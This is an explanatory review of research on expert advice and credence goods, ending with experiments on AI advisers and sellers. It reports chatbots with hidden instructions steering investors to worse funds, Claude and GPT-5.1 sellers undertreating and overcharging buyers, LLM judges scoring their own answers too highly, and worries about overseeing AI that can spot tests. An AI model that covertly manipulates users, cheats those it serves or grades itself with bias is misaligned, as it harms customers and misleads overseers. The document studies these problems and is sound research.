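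Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani's *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012) analyses the commissions that sellers pay to advisers. Customers who suspect that an adviser earns a commission trust the advice less, so they may do better to pay the adviser a fee instead. Customers who take free advice at face value see no reason to pay a fee, and sellers can charge them more for the product and pass part of the money to the adviser.

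Banning commissions also has drawbacks. In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, from the same year, Inderst and Ottaviani point out that commissions make advisers respond to suppliers' costs. A supplier with low costs can afford to pay a larger commission, so advisers may steer customers towards a product that is cheaper to provide. Capping commissions or forcing advisers to disclose them can therefore make some markets less efficient.

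### Doctors who sell medicines

Japanese doctors often sell the medicines they prescribe and keep the profit. Iizuka (2007), in *Experts' agency problems*, studied how they chose among drugs for high blood pressure, where several products can treat the same patient. The markup influenced which drug they prescribed, although they also considered what the patient would pay.

Iizuka's later study, *Physician Agency and Adoption of Generic Pharmaceuticals* (2012), was less favorable to doctors. It used records that tracked prescriptions over time to examine how doctors chose between brand-name drugs and cheaper generics. Doctors often disregarded the patient's costs, which helps explain why they seldom chose generics. They did respond to the difference in markups, and were more likely to prescribe a generic when it earned them more. But generics' markup advantage didn't last long, which limited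 its effect on their use.

These studies show that profits affect prescriptions, but they don't show what happens when doctors stop selling drugs. South Korea provides a more direct test because in July 2000 it prohibited doctors from dispensing most medicines and pharmacists from prescribing them. *Antibiotic use following a Korean national policy to prohibit medication dispensing by physicians* (Park and colleagues, 2005) compared insurance claims from before and after the change.

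| Patient's illness | Received antibiotics before | Received antibiotics after |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 80.8% | 72.8% |
| Bacterial | 91.6% | 89.7% |

Antibiotics don't work against viruses, so their use fell more where they were useless. This suggests that the reform reduced overtreatment without causing much undertreatment. But the reform applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group to rule out other causes. Nearly three-quarters of patients with viral illnesses still received antibiotics, even though their doctors no longer earned anything by selling them. Habit, uncertain diagnoses and patients' expectations may all help explain this.

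Researchers in China separated the two roles for one patient at a time. In Lu's experiment, described earlier, doctors prescribed more expensive drugs to insured patients only when they expected to profit from the sale. In *Addressing Antibiotic Abuse in China* (2014), Currie, Lin and Meng sent test patients to doctors to find out whether financial incentives or patient demand caused unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions. They removed the doctor's financial incentive on some visits and concluded that the incentive was the main cause, at least for young, healthy patients like the testers.

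Separation looks less beneficial for heart disease. Some American cardiologists can both diagnose a narrowed artery and widen it, while others have to refer the patient to a colleague. In *Tradeoffs from Integrating Diagnosis and Treatment in Markets for Health Care* (2007), Afendulis and Kessler found that combining the two roles raised spending but improved the results for some patients. A cardiologist who treats arteries may learn a good deal about diagnosing them, whereas a pharmacist who fills a prescription learns little that the doctor would want to know. Separation could therefore harm heart patients more than it harms people who need pills.

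### Why a neutral adviser might not work hard

An engineer paid 100 per report has no reason to lie, but she earns the same whether she inspects the car for five minutes or an hour, so the fee doesn't reward her for being thorough.

Paying the diagnosing mechanic a bonus when the repair works wouldn't ensure a careful diagnosis. The expensive remedy always works, so she could collect the bonus every time by recommending it without looking at the car. A bonus for a low repair bill would encourage her to recommend the cheap remedy instead. To reward careful diagnosis alone, the customer would have to know what the car needed.

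*Second Opinions and Price Competition* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 2003) models experts who choose how much effort to put into a diagnosis when customers can't observe that effort. A customer can check a diagnosis by asking another expert, because there are so many possible problems that two careless experts are very unlikely to name the same one. An expert who guesses therefore risks losing the customer when the answers don't match.

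Price competition can weaken this threat, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a careful diagnosis costs the expert 1, and a quarter of her customers ask someone else and leave if the answers differ. If she earns 5 from each customer who stays, guessing loses her 1.25 on average, so she diagnoses carefully. If competition cuts her profit to 3, guessing loses her only 0.75, so she guesses. The lower price still attracts customers because they can't see that she is putting in less effort. Fixed prices can therefore improve the quality of advice.

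As with overcharging, the threat can't eliminate the problem entirely, because customers wouldn't pay for second opinions if every expert were careful.

### How much accuracy sellers buy

In one version of the 576-participant experiment described earlier, Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023, *Serving Consumers in an Uncertain World*) measured effort by letting sellers choose how accurate their diagnosis would be and pay for it themselves. Accuracy of 50%, no better than a coin toss, was free. Accuracy of 80% cost 3.6 points, and a perfect diagnosis cost 10.

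A perfect diagnosis was best for the buyer and seller together. Raising accuracy from 80% to 100% cost the seller another 6.4 points, but it saved the pair an average of 13.6 points by preventing unsolved problems and unnecessary treatment. But sellers bought a perfect diagnosis only 14% of the time. They most often chose 80% accuracy, and 18% of the time they bought no accuracy.

The results at equal markups are the most relevant to neutral advisers. At these prices, a seller who cared only about profit would have spent nothing on diagnosis, since she could avoid paying compensation by giving everyone the expensive remedy. The sellers in the experiment spent an average of 3.56 points. This was not significantly less than they spent when the cheap remedy was more profitable and they therefore had a financial reason to find out who needed it.

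Goodwill probably explains part of this. Sellers who had shown more concern for others in a test before the experiment spent more on diagnosis. But they still bought far less accuracy than would have been best, and buyers could not see how much accuracy their sellers had bought. When an insurer paid for the treatment, average accuracy fell slightly, from 77.2% to 75.3%.

Separation may work better if customers can reward advisers afterwards. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) cites a model by Bester and Dahm in which separating diagnosis from treatment can produce the best possible outcome, even though the customer's evaluation of the service is subjective.

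### Advisers who try hard but diagnose badly

A neutral, hard-working adviser can still be wrong. *The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services* (Liu, Rasch and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which some experts always diagnose correctly, others sometimes don't, and customers can't tell them apart.

A poor diagnosis can be worse than none. In the running example, where half of all problems are major, giving everyone the expensive remedy produces an average gain of 10 − 6 = 4. Following a diagnosis that is right with probability a produces an average gain of 1 + 5a, so an expert should ignore her diagnosis unless it is right more than 60% of the time. At 55%, following it produces an average gain of only 3.75.

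Liu and colleagues find that an efficient outcome is always possible, but that the market can also settle on a worse one. When markups are equal, a less skilled expert may follow a diagnosis she should ignore. In other cases, both more and less skilled experts give every customer the same remedy regardless of the diagnosis, so making experts slightly better has no effect. A large enough improvement in the weaker experts guarantees an efficient outcome, and Liu and colleagues suggest that AI tools could provide it. Certificates that reveal who is competent can also help, as can small fines for failed treatments.

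### Why able experts avoid algorithmic aids

Experts may be reluctant to use such tools if customers see their use as a sign of weakness. Erlei and Meub cite several studies in which patients or colleagues thought less of doctors who relied on diagnostic aids.

An online experiment tested the effect of this concern with 300 people, divided into groups of three experts and three clients. In each group, one expert could diagnose correctly 75% of the time and the other two only 50%. Clients couldn't see which expert was more accurate, but they could recognise each expert from one round to the next. After ten rounds, experts could pay 10 points per round to raise their accuracy to 90%, which automatically raised their prices by the same amount. The payment improved the expert's own skill in half of the groups and rented an algorithm that she could ignore in the other half.

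Able and less able experts bought the skill improvement about equally often, 64% of the time overall. But the less able experts rented the algorithm 73% of the time, and the able ones only 45%. Erlei and Meub explain the difference as signaling by able experts. The skill improvement makes all experts equally able, so an able expert gains nothing by refusing it. With the algorithm, clients still can't be sure the expert will use it well, and an able expert can show confidence by doing without it and charging less.

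In a second experiment, Erlei and Meub compared this situation with one in which experts had only one round to use the algorithm. There, the difference between able and less able experts disappeared, because a reputation for skill could not bring them future business.

In this setting, the able experts' refusal to use the algorithm did almost no harm. If experts treated clients honestly at equal markups, a client of a less able expert would gain an average of 40 points without the algorithm and 57 with it. A client of an able expert would gain 57 either way, because the extra accuracy was worth only about as much as it cost. But if the algorithm cost 1 point instead of 10, the client would lose about 9 points whenever an able expert refused to use it. As AI aids become cheaper and more accurate, concern for reputation could therefore deprive even the best doctors' patients of better diagnoses.

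The share of clients who received the right treatment rose from 52% to 60% after the algorithm became available, but access to it didn't make experts more honest. Experts who invested tended to choose prices that rewarded undertreatment.

### AI advisers with something to sell

An AI assistant can be like the independent engineer if the user pays for it and nobody else has a stake in its advice. Advertising and commissions can compromise that independence. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT, with merchants paying a fee on each completed sale. In January 2026, it announced a test of labelled advertisements. It promised in both cases that the payments wouldn't influence ChatGPT's recommendations, but a user can't check that by reading an answer.

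An experiment at the University of Bayreuth shows how much a conflict of interest could matter. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary share index and differed only in their fees:

- Fund A took 2 points from each payment and 9% of the final balance.
- Fund B took 6 points from each payment and 3% of the final balance.

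Investors first decided how much to invest each period, and this amount determined which fund was better. If they invested 50, fund A left (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 after fees and fund B left 42.7. If they invested 100, fund A left 89.2 and fund B left 91.2. Fund B is better for every whole-number amount from 67 upwards, and this holds whatever the market does because the index affects both funds equally. An investor who picks the wrong fund can still make a profit and never notice the mistake.

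Some investors chose alone, and others could first chat with an adviser, either a human or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with a hidden instruction to promote a randomly chosen fund. The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the researchers had assigned them to promote.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
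|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without any advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The same chatbot could therefore prevent or cause many mistakes, depending on one instruction. It was more persuasive than ordinary participants, whether promoting the better fund or the worse one. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors consulted one, and the difference between professionals and chatbots promoting the worse fund wasn't statistically significant.

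Chatbot advice also misled investors who would have chosen well alone. Among those who paid in 67 or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did so when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. Some of those who chose correctly without advice may have simply picked the lower percentage fee, which fund B also had, and a plausible argument could easily persuade them to abandon that rule of thumb.

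Warning people about the conflict had no measurable effect. Investors who used the bank's chatbot followed its advice as readily as those who used the neutral one, even though they knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. But they didn't know which fund earned the bonus, so they couldn't tell which recommendation to discount. A more specific warning might work better, but the evidence isn't encouraging. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Salvi and colleagues in which persuasive chatbots led people to choose more sponsored products, and labelling the sponsorship didn't significantly reduce the effect.

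Customer ratings would provide only a weak warning. Users rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 out of 5 on average when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A regulator with thousands of ratings could detect that gap, but a user couldn't detect it from a single conversation.

European law prohibits investment firms from giving staff incentives to recommend one product when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to make clear that a similar rule applies to programming an AI system to favour a product. The EU's AI Act generally requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system, but it doesn't require them to say whose interests the system serves.

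They also propose an automatic check that blocks any recommendation for a product that is certain to leave the customer worse off than an equivalent one. This check would have caught every bad recommendation in the experiment, but it would catch few in medicine or law, where one option is rarely better in every possible case. Separation has the advantage that a regulator can enforce it without knowing the right answer. The regulator only has to find out who pays the adviser and what instructions the company has given its AI system, although both may take some effort.

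### AI models that judge their own work

Developers and users also ask AI models to grade answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. If a model grades its own answers, or those of a closely related model, the producer and the judge are no longer separate.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) measured the resulting bias. A model may score its own answer highly because the answer is good, so the study compared scores from nine AI judges with expert human ratings of the same answers, of which there were more than 5,000. Some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored their own answers higher than the expert ratings justified. They also favoured answers from other models in the same family.

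The relationship between a model and its judge can be hard to see. *Preference Leakage*, another 2025 study, examined models trained on text that a second model had written. When the second model or a related one acted as judge, it favoured the models trained on that text. A developer could therefore choose a judge from another company and still get a biased score.

Goel and colleagues found the same pattern more generally, with AI judges giving higher scores to models that resembled them. This bias differs from a mechanic's because no money changes hands in these cases. One likely cause is that similar models make similar errors, and a judge that would have made the same mistake is less likely to mark it as wrong.

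*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, also from 2025, tested this with mathematics, factual questions and programming, where the right answer is known. Strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But when a strong model was wrong, it was especially likely to prefer its own mistake. Having the model reason at length before giving a verdict made this less likely.

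Greubel and colleagues faced this problem in their own study. They used GPT-5 mini to rate how persuasive each conversation was from 1 to 9, although it had also written the chatbot's side. It gave the chatbot's advice an average of 6.22 and human advice 4.73. The instructions didn't reveal which adviser was which, but a model might still favour its own style. They therefore repeated the ratings with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and got similar results. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5 mini's bias towards its own text explains the whole gap, though both models may rate the same kind of prose highly.

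An unrelated judge removes the advantage a model gets from grading itself, which matters most when a buyer is comparing products from several developers. It doesn't help with mistakes that unrelated models share. It may also be too weak to follow the work, and so miss errors that a stronger judge would have caught, including some in that stronger judge's own work.

A user who consults several judges can show them the first model's working as well as its answer, which preserves some of what that model learned while doing the job. But if the developer chooses the judges, it can try several and publish the most favorable score, much as a factory could look for a lenient auditor.

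## Language models as sellers and buyers in market experiments

The 2011 laboratory experiment tested how people behave when a seller knows what a buyer needs and the buyer doesn't. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, put a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in 2024), into the same market. The model first played both buyer and seller, then only the seller, and finally an agent that human sellers could use to make their decisions. Erlei also tried other models of the time, including GPT-4o, but they had trouble following the game.

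### The market and its predicted results

Four sellers post prices, and each of four buyers hires one of them or stays out. As in 2011, a solved problem is worth 10, the remedies cost 2 and 6, half of all problems are major, and a buyer who stays out receives 1.6. A seller without customers, however, earns nothing. The market lasts one round, so no seller has a reputation to protect. Standard theory, with self-interested sellers, predicts these results:

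| Safeguard | Price | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total for the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 for everyone | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiability | 3 or 7, depending on the remedy | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | 5 for everyone | 5 | 1 | 24 |

These figures differ slightly from the earlier pricing examples because prices must be whole numbers. A seller who charged only her cost would earn nothing, so prices fall no lower than one point above cost. That changes how buyers and sellers share the gain but not its total. If nobody trades, the four buyers receive a total of 6.4.

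### Models on both sides

Erlei first simulated markets in which Claude played all eight participants, with 40 markets for each combination of safeguard and seller's objective. The instructions gave sellers either no objective or one of three: maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or maximise the total payoff of both. Buyers couldn't see the seller's objective.

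Without liability, no buyer hired a seller in any of the 320 markets, whereas every buyer did with liability, and total income reached the maximum of 24.

High prices explain most of the collapse. In the market without safeguards, sellers maximising their own payoff charged 5 and 8. A buyer who expects to get the cheap remedy and be charged 8 should stay out, because he would lose 3 on average. These sellers did undertreat and overcharge whenever they could. But buyers also avoided sellers who would have treated them well. Under verifiability, sellers maximising the total payoff posted equal markups, at prices of 4 and 8, and chose the right remedy. Each buyer would have gained 4 on average by hiring one, but none did.

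Sellers with considerate-sounding objectives didn't always behave honestly. Under liability, sellers maximising the total payoff overcharged 92% of the time, because overcharging moves money from buyer to seller without changing the total. Sellers with the fairness objective almost always charged the honest price under liability, but under verifiability they undertreated about half of the buyers with major problems. They had posted a price of 5 for both remedies, so neither option was fair. Curing a major problem would give the buyer 5 and cost the seller 1, while undertreating it would cost the buyer 5 and earn the seller 3.

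### Human buyers with human and model sellers

Erlei then recruited about 300 Americans online for each role. Only 15% to 20% of sellers chose to overcharge, although about 30% planned to cheat at least one of their four possible customers. Without safeguards, about 66% of buyers hired a seller, compared with 67% with verifiability and 78% with liability.

Verifiability made almost no difference, as in 2011, but unequal markups can't fully explain the result this time. About half of the price lists in Erlei's verifiability condition had equal markups, which were rare in 2011. Sellers often posted the same prices without safeguards, when equal markups give buyers no assurance, so many sellers may just have added the same profit to each cost.

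In the next experiment, human buyers knew they were facing Claude as the seller. Claude's instructions were to maximise the payoff of a human who would receive the money. Some versions also included 300 records from the simulated or the human markets. Erlei calls this training, although it only added text to the prompt and didn't change the model.

| Safeguard | Efficiency with human sellers | Efficiency with Claude as seller |
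|---|---|---|
| Neither | 61% | 37–38% |
| Verifiability | 65% | 39–43% |
| Liability | 84% | 83–84% |

Efficiency here means total income as a share of the most the market could have earned, so a market with no trade would score 27%.

Without safeguards, between 44% and 50% of buyers hired Claude, compared with 66% who hired a human. They were right to be cautious, because Claude undertreated every major problem and billed everyone for the expensive remedy. Under liability, buyers hired Claude as often as they hired humans.

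Claude earned more than human sellers and left buyers with less in eight of the nine combinations of safeguard and records. Even under liability, Claude without any records charged 8, so the sellers in a market earned 12.4 in total and the buyers 7.6, whereas buyers earned more than sellers in the human markets. The exception was liability with records from simulated markets, where Claude charged only 6.

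Under verifiability, the records also led to a misunderstanding that left buyers worse off. Claude charged 4 and 7 without records, but 4 and 8 after receiving records from human markets. The higher price attracted more buyers, raising the share who hired a seller from about half to 66%. The theory predicts this because the markups are equal at 4 and 8, and it assumes that a seller who earns the same either way will be honest. But Claude, which was instructed to consider only the seller's payoff, gave everyone the cheap remedy. Buyers who expected to gain 4 on average from honest treatment gained only 1, less than the 1.6 they could have had by staying out.

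### Human sellers who delegate to a model

Erlei also let about 300 human sellers delegate their pricing and treatment decisions to Claude. In one version, Claude always maximised the seller's payoff. In the other, the seller could choose among the three objectives or give Claude none. A large majority delegated in both versions, and being able to choose the objective raised the delegation rate by 6 to 9 percentage points.

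When profit was the only objective available, delegation replaced mostly honest sellers with a model that cheated whenever cheating was profitable. When sellers could choose the objective, a small majority picked one that took account of the buyer's payoff, most often the total payoff, and about 20% picked fairness. They didn't know that buyers might see their choice, so they weren't choosing an objective to attract customers.

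Erlei then showed 610 buyers the sellers' prices and which sellers had delegated. Some buyers also saw the objectives. These are the results without liability or verifiability, with average income per person:

| Claude's objective | Buyers see it | Buyers who hired a seller | Efficiency | Buyer's income | Seller's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the seller | Yes | 80% | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
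| Chosen by the seller | No | 66% | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always the seller's payoff | Yes | 56% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always the seller's payoff | No | 70% | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Disclosing the models' objectives helped because the sellers with the lowest prices were the worst for buyers. Claude charged 3 for the cheap remedy and 5 for the expensive one when it maximised the seller's payoff, and 4 and 8 when it maximised the total payoff. A buyer who can't see the objectives may prefer the lower prices, but that seller gives him the cheap remedy and bills him 5, so he gains nothing on average. The seller with the higher prices cures his problem, so he gains at least 2 even if she always bills him 8. When buyers could see the objectives, the share choosing a seller whose model maximised her own payoff fell from 53% to 11%, and the share choosing one whose model maximised the total rose from 20%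 to 58%.

When every model served only its seller, disclosure deterred buyers, and the share choosing a human seller rose from 20% to 53%. Disclosing the bank chatbot's conflict of interest did not deter investors in the Bayreuth experiment, who had no rival adviser to choose.

Disclosure still helped under verifiability. Efficiency was 72% when buyers could see the objectives sellers had chosen, and between 47% and 56% in the other three versions. Under liability, the differences between versions weren't statistically significant, so disclosure was most useful where buyers couldn't rely on liability.

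Sellers may still resist it. Without safeguards, they earned the most when every model served its seller and buyers couldn't see that. Verifiability reversed this incentive, and sellers earned 1.5 on average when buyers could see the objectives the sellers had chosen, and 1.0 or less otherwise.

### GPT-5.1 over 16 rounds

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the simulations using GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, for every buyer and seller. They ran 600 one-round markets with the same safeguards and objectives. They also ran 16-round markets without liability, 15 for each combination of conditions. In half of these longer markets, buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds.

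In one round, every buyer again entered the market under liability. Without safeguards, buyers hired only sellers who were maximising the total payoff and charged 2 and 6, which just covered their costs. Under verifiability, buyers also hired sellers with no objective, who charged 4 and 7, although the markups at those prices reward undertreatment. The buyers' expected gain from hiring these sellers was only 1, less than from staying out. They avoided sellers who charged 5 and 9, where the markups are equal. Erlei and Meub conclude that GPT-5.1 buyers responded to price levels and ignored what the markups revealed about the seller's incentives.

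Over 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and most buyers began to trade, but the fraud continued. The table shows results without verifiability or recognisable sellers, next to those for the students in the same condition of the 2011 experiment:

| Seller | Buyers who traded | Average price paid | Customers per active seller | Undertreatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2011 | 73% | 5.4 | 1.5 | 73% |
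| GPT-5.1, no objective | 77% | 4.7 | 3.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 67% | 3.9 | 3.2 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 100% | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 100% | 3.4 | 3.5 | 6% |

A buyer who stays out of the market earns 1.6 per round. One who pays 3.9 for the cheap remedy can expect to gain only about 1.1, and one who pays 4.7 can expect even less. Buyers' actual income, including rounds without a trade, was higher, averaging 2.5 per round with own-payoff sellers and 1.6 with sellers who had no objective. These sellers undertreated almost every major problem, so the buyers who traded must have had minor problems more than half the time. Competition lowered prices but didn't improve treatment.

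One seller often served at least three of the four buyers. Erlei and Meub link this to buyers' focus on low prices. The buyers probably also tended to make similar choices because they were all copies of the same model. Buyers using different models might spread their purchases across more sellers.

Verifiability didn't help GPT-5.1 buyers much. Sellers given no objective or the own-payoff objective still undertreated at least 97% of buyers with major problems, compared with 53% among the students. Buyers paid less than 3 on average, so the market came close to the theory's prediction for a market with no safeguards.

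Letting buyers recognise sellers had small and inconsistent effects. In theory it should have had none, because everyone knew the game would end after round 16. A seller has nothing to lose by cheating in the last round. Buyers expect this however she behaves in round 15, so she has no reason to be honest in round 15 either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. In practice, when buyers could recognise them, sellers with no objective cheated slightly less, while sellers with the fairness objective overtreated more often in the market without safeguards but less often under verifiability.

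The reported effects of reputation on income are harder to trust. For sellers maximising their own payoff, total income per round fell from 15.2 to 9.8 when buyers could recognise them. It should have risen, because these sellers undertreated every major problem in both conditions and more buyers traded when they could recognise sellers. The most likely explanation is that more buyers happened to have major problems in the condition with recognisable sellers.

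Efficiency comparisons with the students can also mislead. Erlei and Meub report efficiency of 47% for GPT-5.1 sellers with no objective and 13% for students in the markets shown in the table. Both figures measure the gain over not trading, but student sellers received 1.6 for staying out, while GPT-5.1 sellers received nothing. Without trade, total income would therefore be 12.8 with students and 6.4 with GPT-5.1. Actual total income was almost the same, 14.3 with students and 14.6 with GPT-5.1, although the students' total includes payments to sellers who had no customers.

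Considerate objectives nearly eliminated undertreatment, but they could lose the seller money. Without verifiability, sellers maximising the total payoff lost about 1 per round. With verifiability, sellers with the fairness objective earned 0.9 to 1.2 per round, more than those with no objective or the own-payoff objective. Erlei's human sellers also benefited most from disclosing their chosen objectives under verifiability. But all the sellers in each GPT-5.1 market had the same objective, so these simulations don't show that a fair seller would outcompete a selfish rival.

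### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that every model buyer entered the market when sellers were liable, and that model sellers usually cheated unless their objective took account of the buyer. The studies differ on what attracts buyers. As a buyer, Claude stayed out even when honest sellers offered equal markups, while GPT-5.1 entered when prices were low enough. Human buyers were more willing to hire Claude when its markups were equal, and GPT-5.1 sellers exploited buyers who ignored markups, so choosing a seller by markups or by price can fail.

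Other recent papers study related markets but don't repeat the credence-goods experiments. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates a market for "lemons" with language models, but its product is an experience good, because buyers learn the true quality after each purchase and can vote on whether the seller described it accurately. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) examines AI on the buyer's side in outpatient care and reports that it can change patients' dealings with doctors. Erlei is an author of both credence-goods studies, and each used a single model that newer ones have since replaced.

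The design limits how far the results apply to real AI services. As in the 2011 experiment, sellers always know the right remedy, so neither study measures honest mistakes. The simulations also use the same model as buyer and seller, so the buyer lacks one fact but could understand any explanation the seller gave. A patient who relies on a system that reasons better than he does might not understand its explanations.

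The instructions may also have encouraged cheating. The model had to play a participant, stay in character and find a strategy for a game between "Player A" and "Player B". In markets without liability, the instructions also included a reminder that it had no legal obligation to solve the buyer's problem. A model that cheats Player B in a game might not recommend unnecessary surgery to a patient. Even the sellers with no objective received these instructions, so their behaviour doesn't necessarily show how the model would treat ordinary users.

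### Can a buyer verify the objective?

Disclosure worked in Erlei's experiment because he controlled the software and showed buyers the model's real objective. A real seller could give her model one objective and advertise another. Suppose she charges 4 for the cheap remedy and 8 for the expensive one, and claims that her model maximises the total payoff. If the claim is true and the model bills honestly, she earns 2 per customer. If the model secretly maximises her own payoff, it gives everyone the cheap remedy and bills them 8, so she earns 6 per customer. Every seller would then make the same claim, and buyers would learn nothing from it. Erlei expects buyers to treat such statements as uninformative unless regulation makes them credible.

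A regulator could demand a copy of the instructions, but would also need to know that the company used them with every customer. The secure hardware that can certify which model is running might be extended to certify its instructions. Even then, a developer can train a model to favour certain products without mentioning them in any prompt.

A buyer who knows the true objective may still misjudge what the model will do. He might not guess that a seller maximising the total payoff would overcharge him under liability, or that a seller with the fairness objective would sometimes leave his problem unsolved. He also needs evidence of how models with a disclosed objective have treated people like him before he can rely on that objective.

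He could instead use an agent of his own. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak et al., 2025) distinguishes between AI agents that users bring to a market and those that a platform lends them. The platform's agent may have better data and be easier to use, but it can steer users towards the platform's interests, and users have less opportunity to inspect it. A user who brings his own agent has more control over its objective because he can write its instructions, but the agent must also be good at choosing sellers. GPT-5.1 buyers kept hiring sellers who undertreated them, even though the buyers had no stake in the sellers' profits.

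## What the remedies presuppose, and whether AI supplies it

Few patients can judge a surgeon's work, yet they can reasonably agree to an operation because examiners, courts and other surgeons keep her in check. People who can't judge an AI system might rely on similar institutions. That hope rests on three assumptions, which usually hold for surgeons but may fail for AI:

- Somebody can judge the seller. The patient can't tell whether he needed the operation, but other surgeons often can.
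- Penalties change what the seller does. A surgeon who could lose her licence has a reason to be careful.
- The seller can't tell a test from ordinary business. An investigator who poses as a customer learns little if she recognises him.

### Are cleverer agents harder to control?

Economists would call the surgeon an "agent" and the patient her "principal", because he delegates a task to her and can't fully observe what she knows or does. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, use this framework to analyse liability for AI systems that act on people's behalf. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, combines it with the law of agency.

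The economist Robin Hanson used the same framework in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* to answer a warning from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expected AI to become very good at goals that are easy to measure, such as getting Bob to vote for Alice, but worse at helping Bob work out whether electing Alice would create the society he wants. Investors might end up with advisers who merely convince them that their money has had an impact. Such advice would be a credence good in the same sense as organic food.

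Hanson replied that agents have always profited from what their principals can't see, and that the principals' losses probably grow in proportion to the value the agents create. Suppose an agent creates 100 and the principal loses 20 of it, keeping 80. If a more capable agent creates 200 and the principal loses 40, he keeps 160. For AI to make people poorer, the losses would have to grow much faster than the gains, and Hanson knew of no support for this in the economic literature. Economic models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and they still tend to produce modest losses. He also gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch, who isn't obviously worse off with a cleverer adviser.

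Critics answered in 2020 that these models usually assume a principal who knows everything the agent could do, and courts that enforce their contract. They searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent and found only two. The credence-goods model has the same limitation, because its buyer knows the two possible treatments, what they cost and how likely he is to need each, and lacks only the diagnosis. A patient whose AI system proposes a treatment that no doctor has heard of would also lack much of that other knowledge.

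The young monarch also has help from judges, generals and rival courtiers who understand what the adviser is doing. An AI system that outperformed every human would be more like an adviser in a kingdom where everyone else is a child.

Hanson puts the burden of proof on people who think AI is different. His own list of what makes agents hard to control supports both sides. Agents on the list can coordinate easily, which may be true of thousands of copies of one model, but they are also hard to replace, whereas users can often switch to a rival model. Economic theory therefore doesn't settle the question. People might not stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to account, because buyers of a credence good may never notice that they have a reason to stop.

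### How a novice can judge an expert

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) examines how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

A novice can rarely check the technical claims in an argument, but he can notice when one expert answers every objection while her opponent leaves several unanswered. Goldman regards this as a sign, though not proof, that she knows more. Speed and polish are weaker signs, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. Language models write quickly and fluently whether they are right or wrong, so a user can learn almost nothing from their polish about whether an answer is correct.

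Counting experts helps only if they form their opinions at least partly independently. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert who is right 80% of the time accepts it. She is four times as likely to do so if it is true, so its probability rises to 80%. An equally reliable, independent expert who agrees multiplies the odds by four again and raises the probability to 94%. In general, the second expert's agreement multiplies the odds by

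P(she agrees | the first expert is right) / P(she agrees | the first expert is wrong)

If she copies the first expert, both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. Goldman points out that her opinion also adds nothing if she agrees only 70% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether the first expert is right or wrong. A thousand followers of one guru therefore provide no more evidence than the guru alone, and the same goes for AI models that repeat each other's mistakes.

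In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that this principle isn't always true and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. For example, if a follower chose her guru carefully from several candidates, her choice is evidence that he is reliable.

An expert's interests are often easier to discover than her competence. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A patient can find out who paid for a study without understanding any chemistry. But he will find it much harder to detect a bias that a whole profession shares.

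Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can use them without already knowing the right answers, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can assess later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day everyone in the city will know. Similarly, a driver who can't repair his car can see whether it runs after the mechanic has worked on it. A doctor who picks an effective medicine from tens of thousands is unlikely to have done so by guessing.

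Experts who have proved themselves in this way can train others and vouch for them. A patient's trust in a young surgeon can therefore rest on her teachers' results, which other people saw long before she qualified. Goldman still calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed", because a novice often can't find out an expert's record when he needs it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with him that a novice is unlikely to settle the disputed question himself, but argues for giving up the problem as Goldman poses it.

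### When no human knows better

Credentials and agreement lose much of their value for an AI system that outperforms every human in its field, because human examiners can't easily tell who is right when the system disagrees with them.

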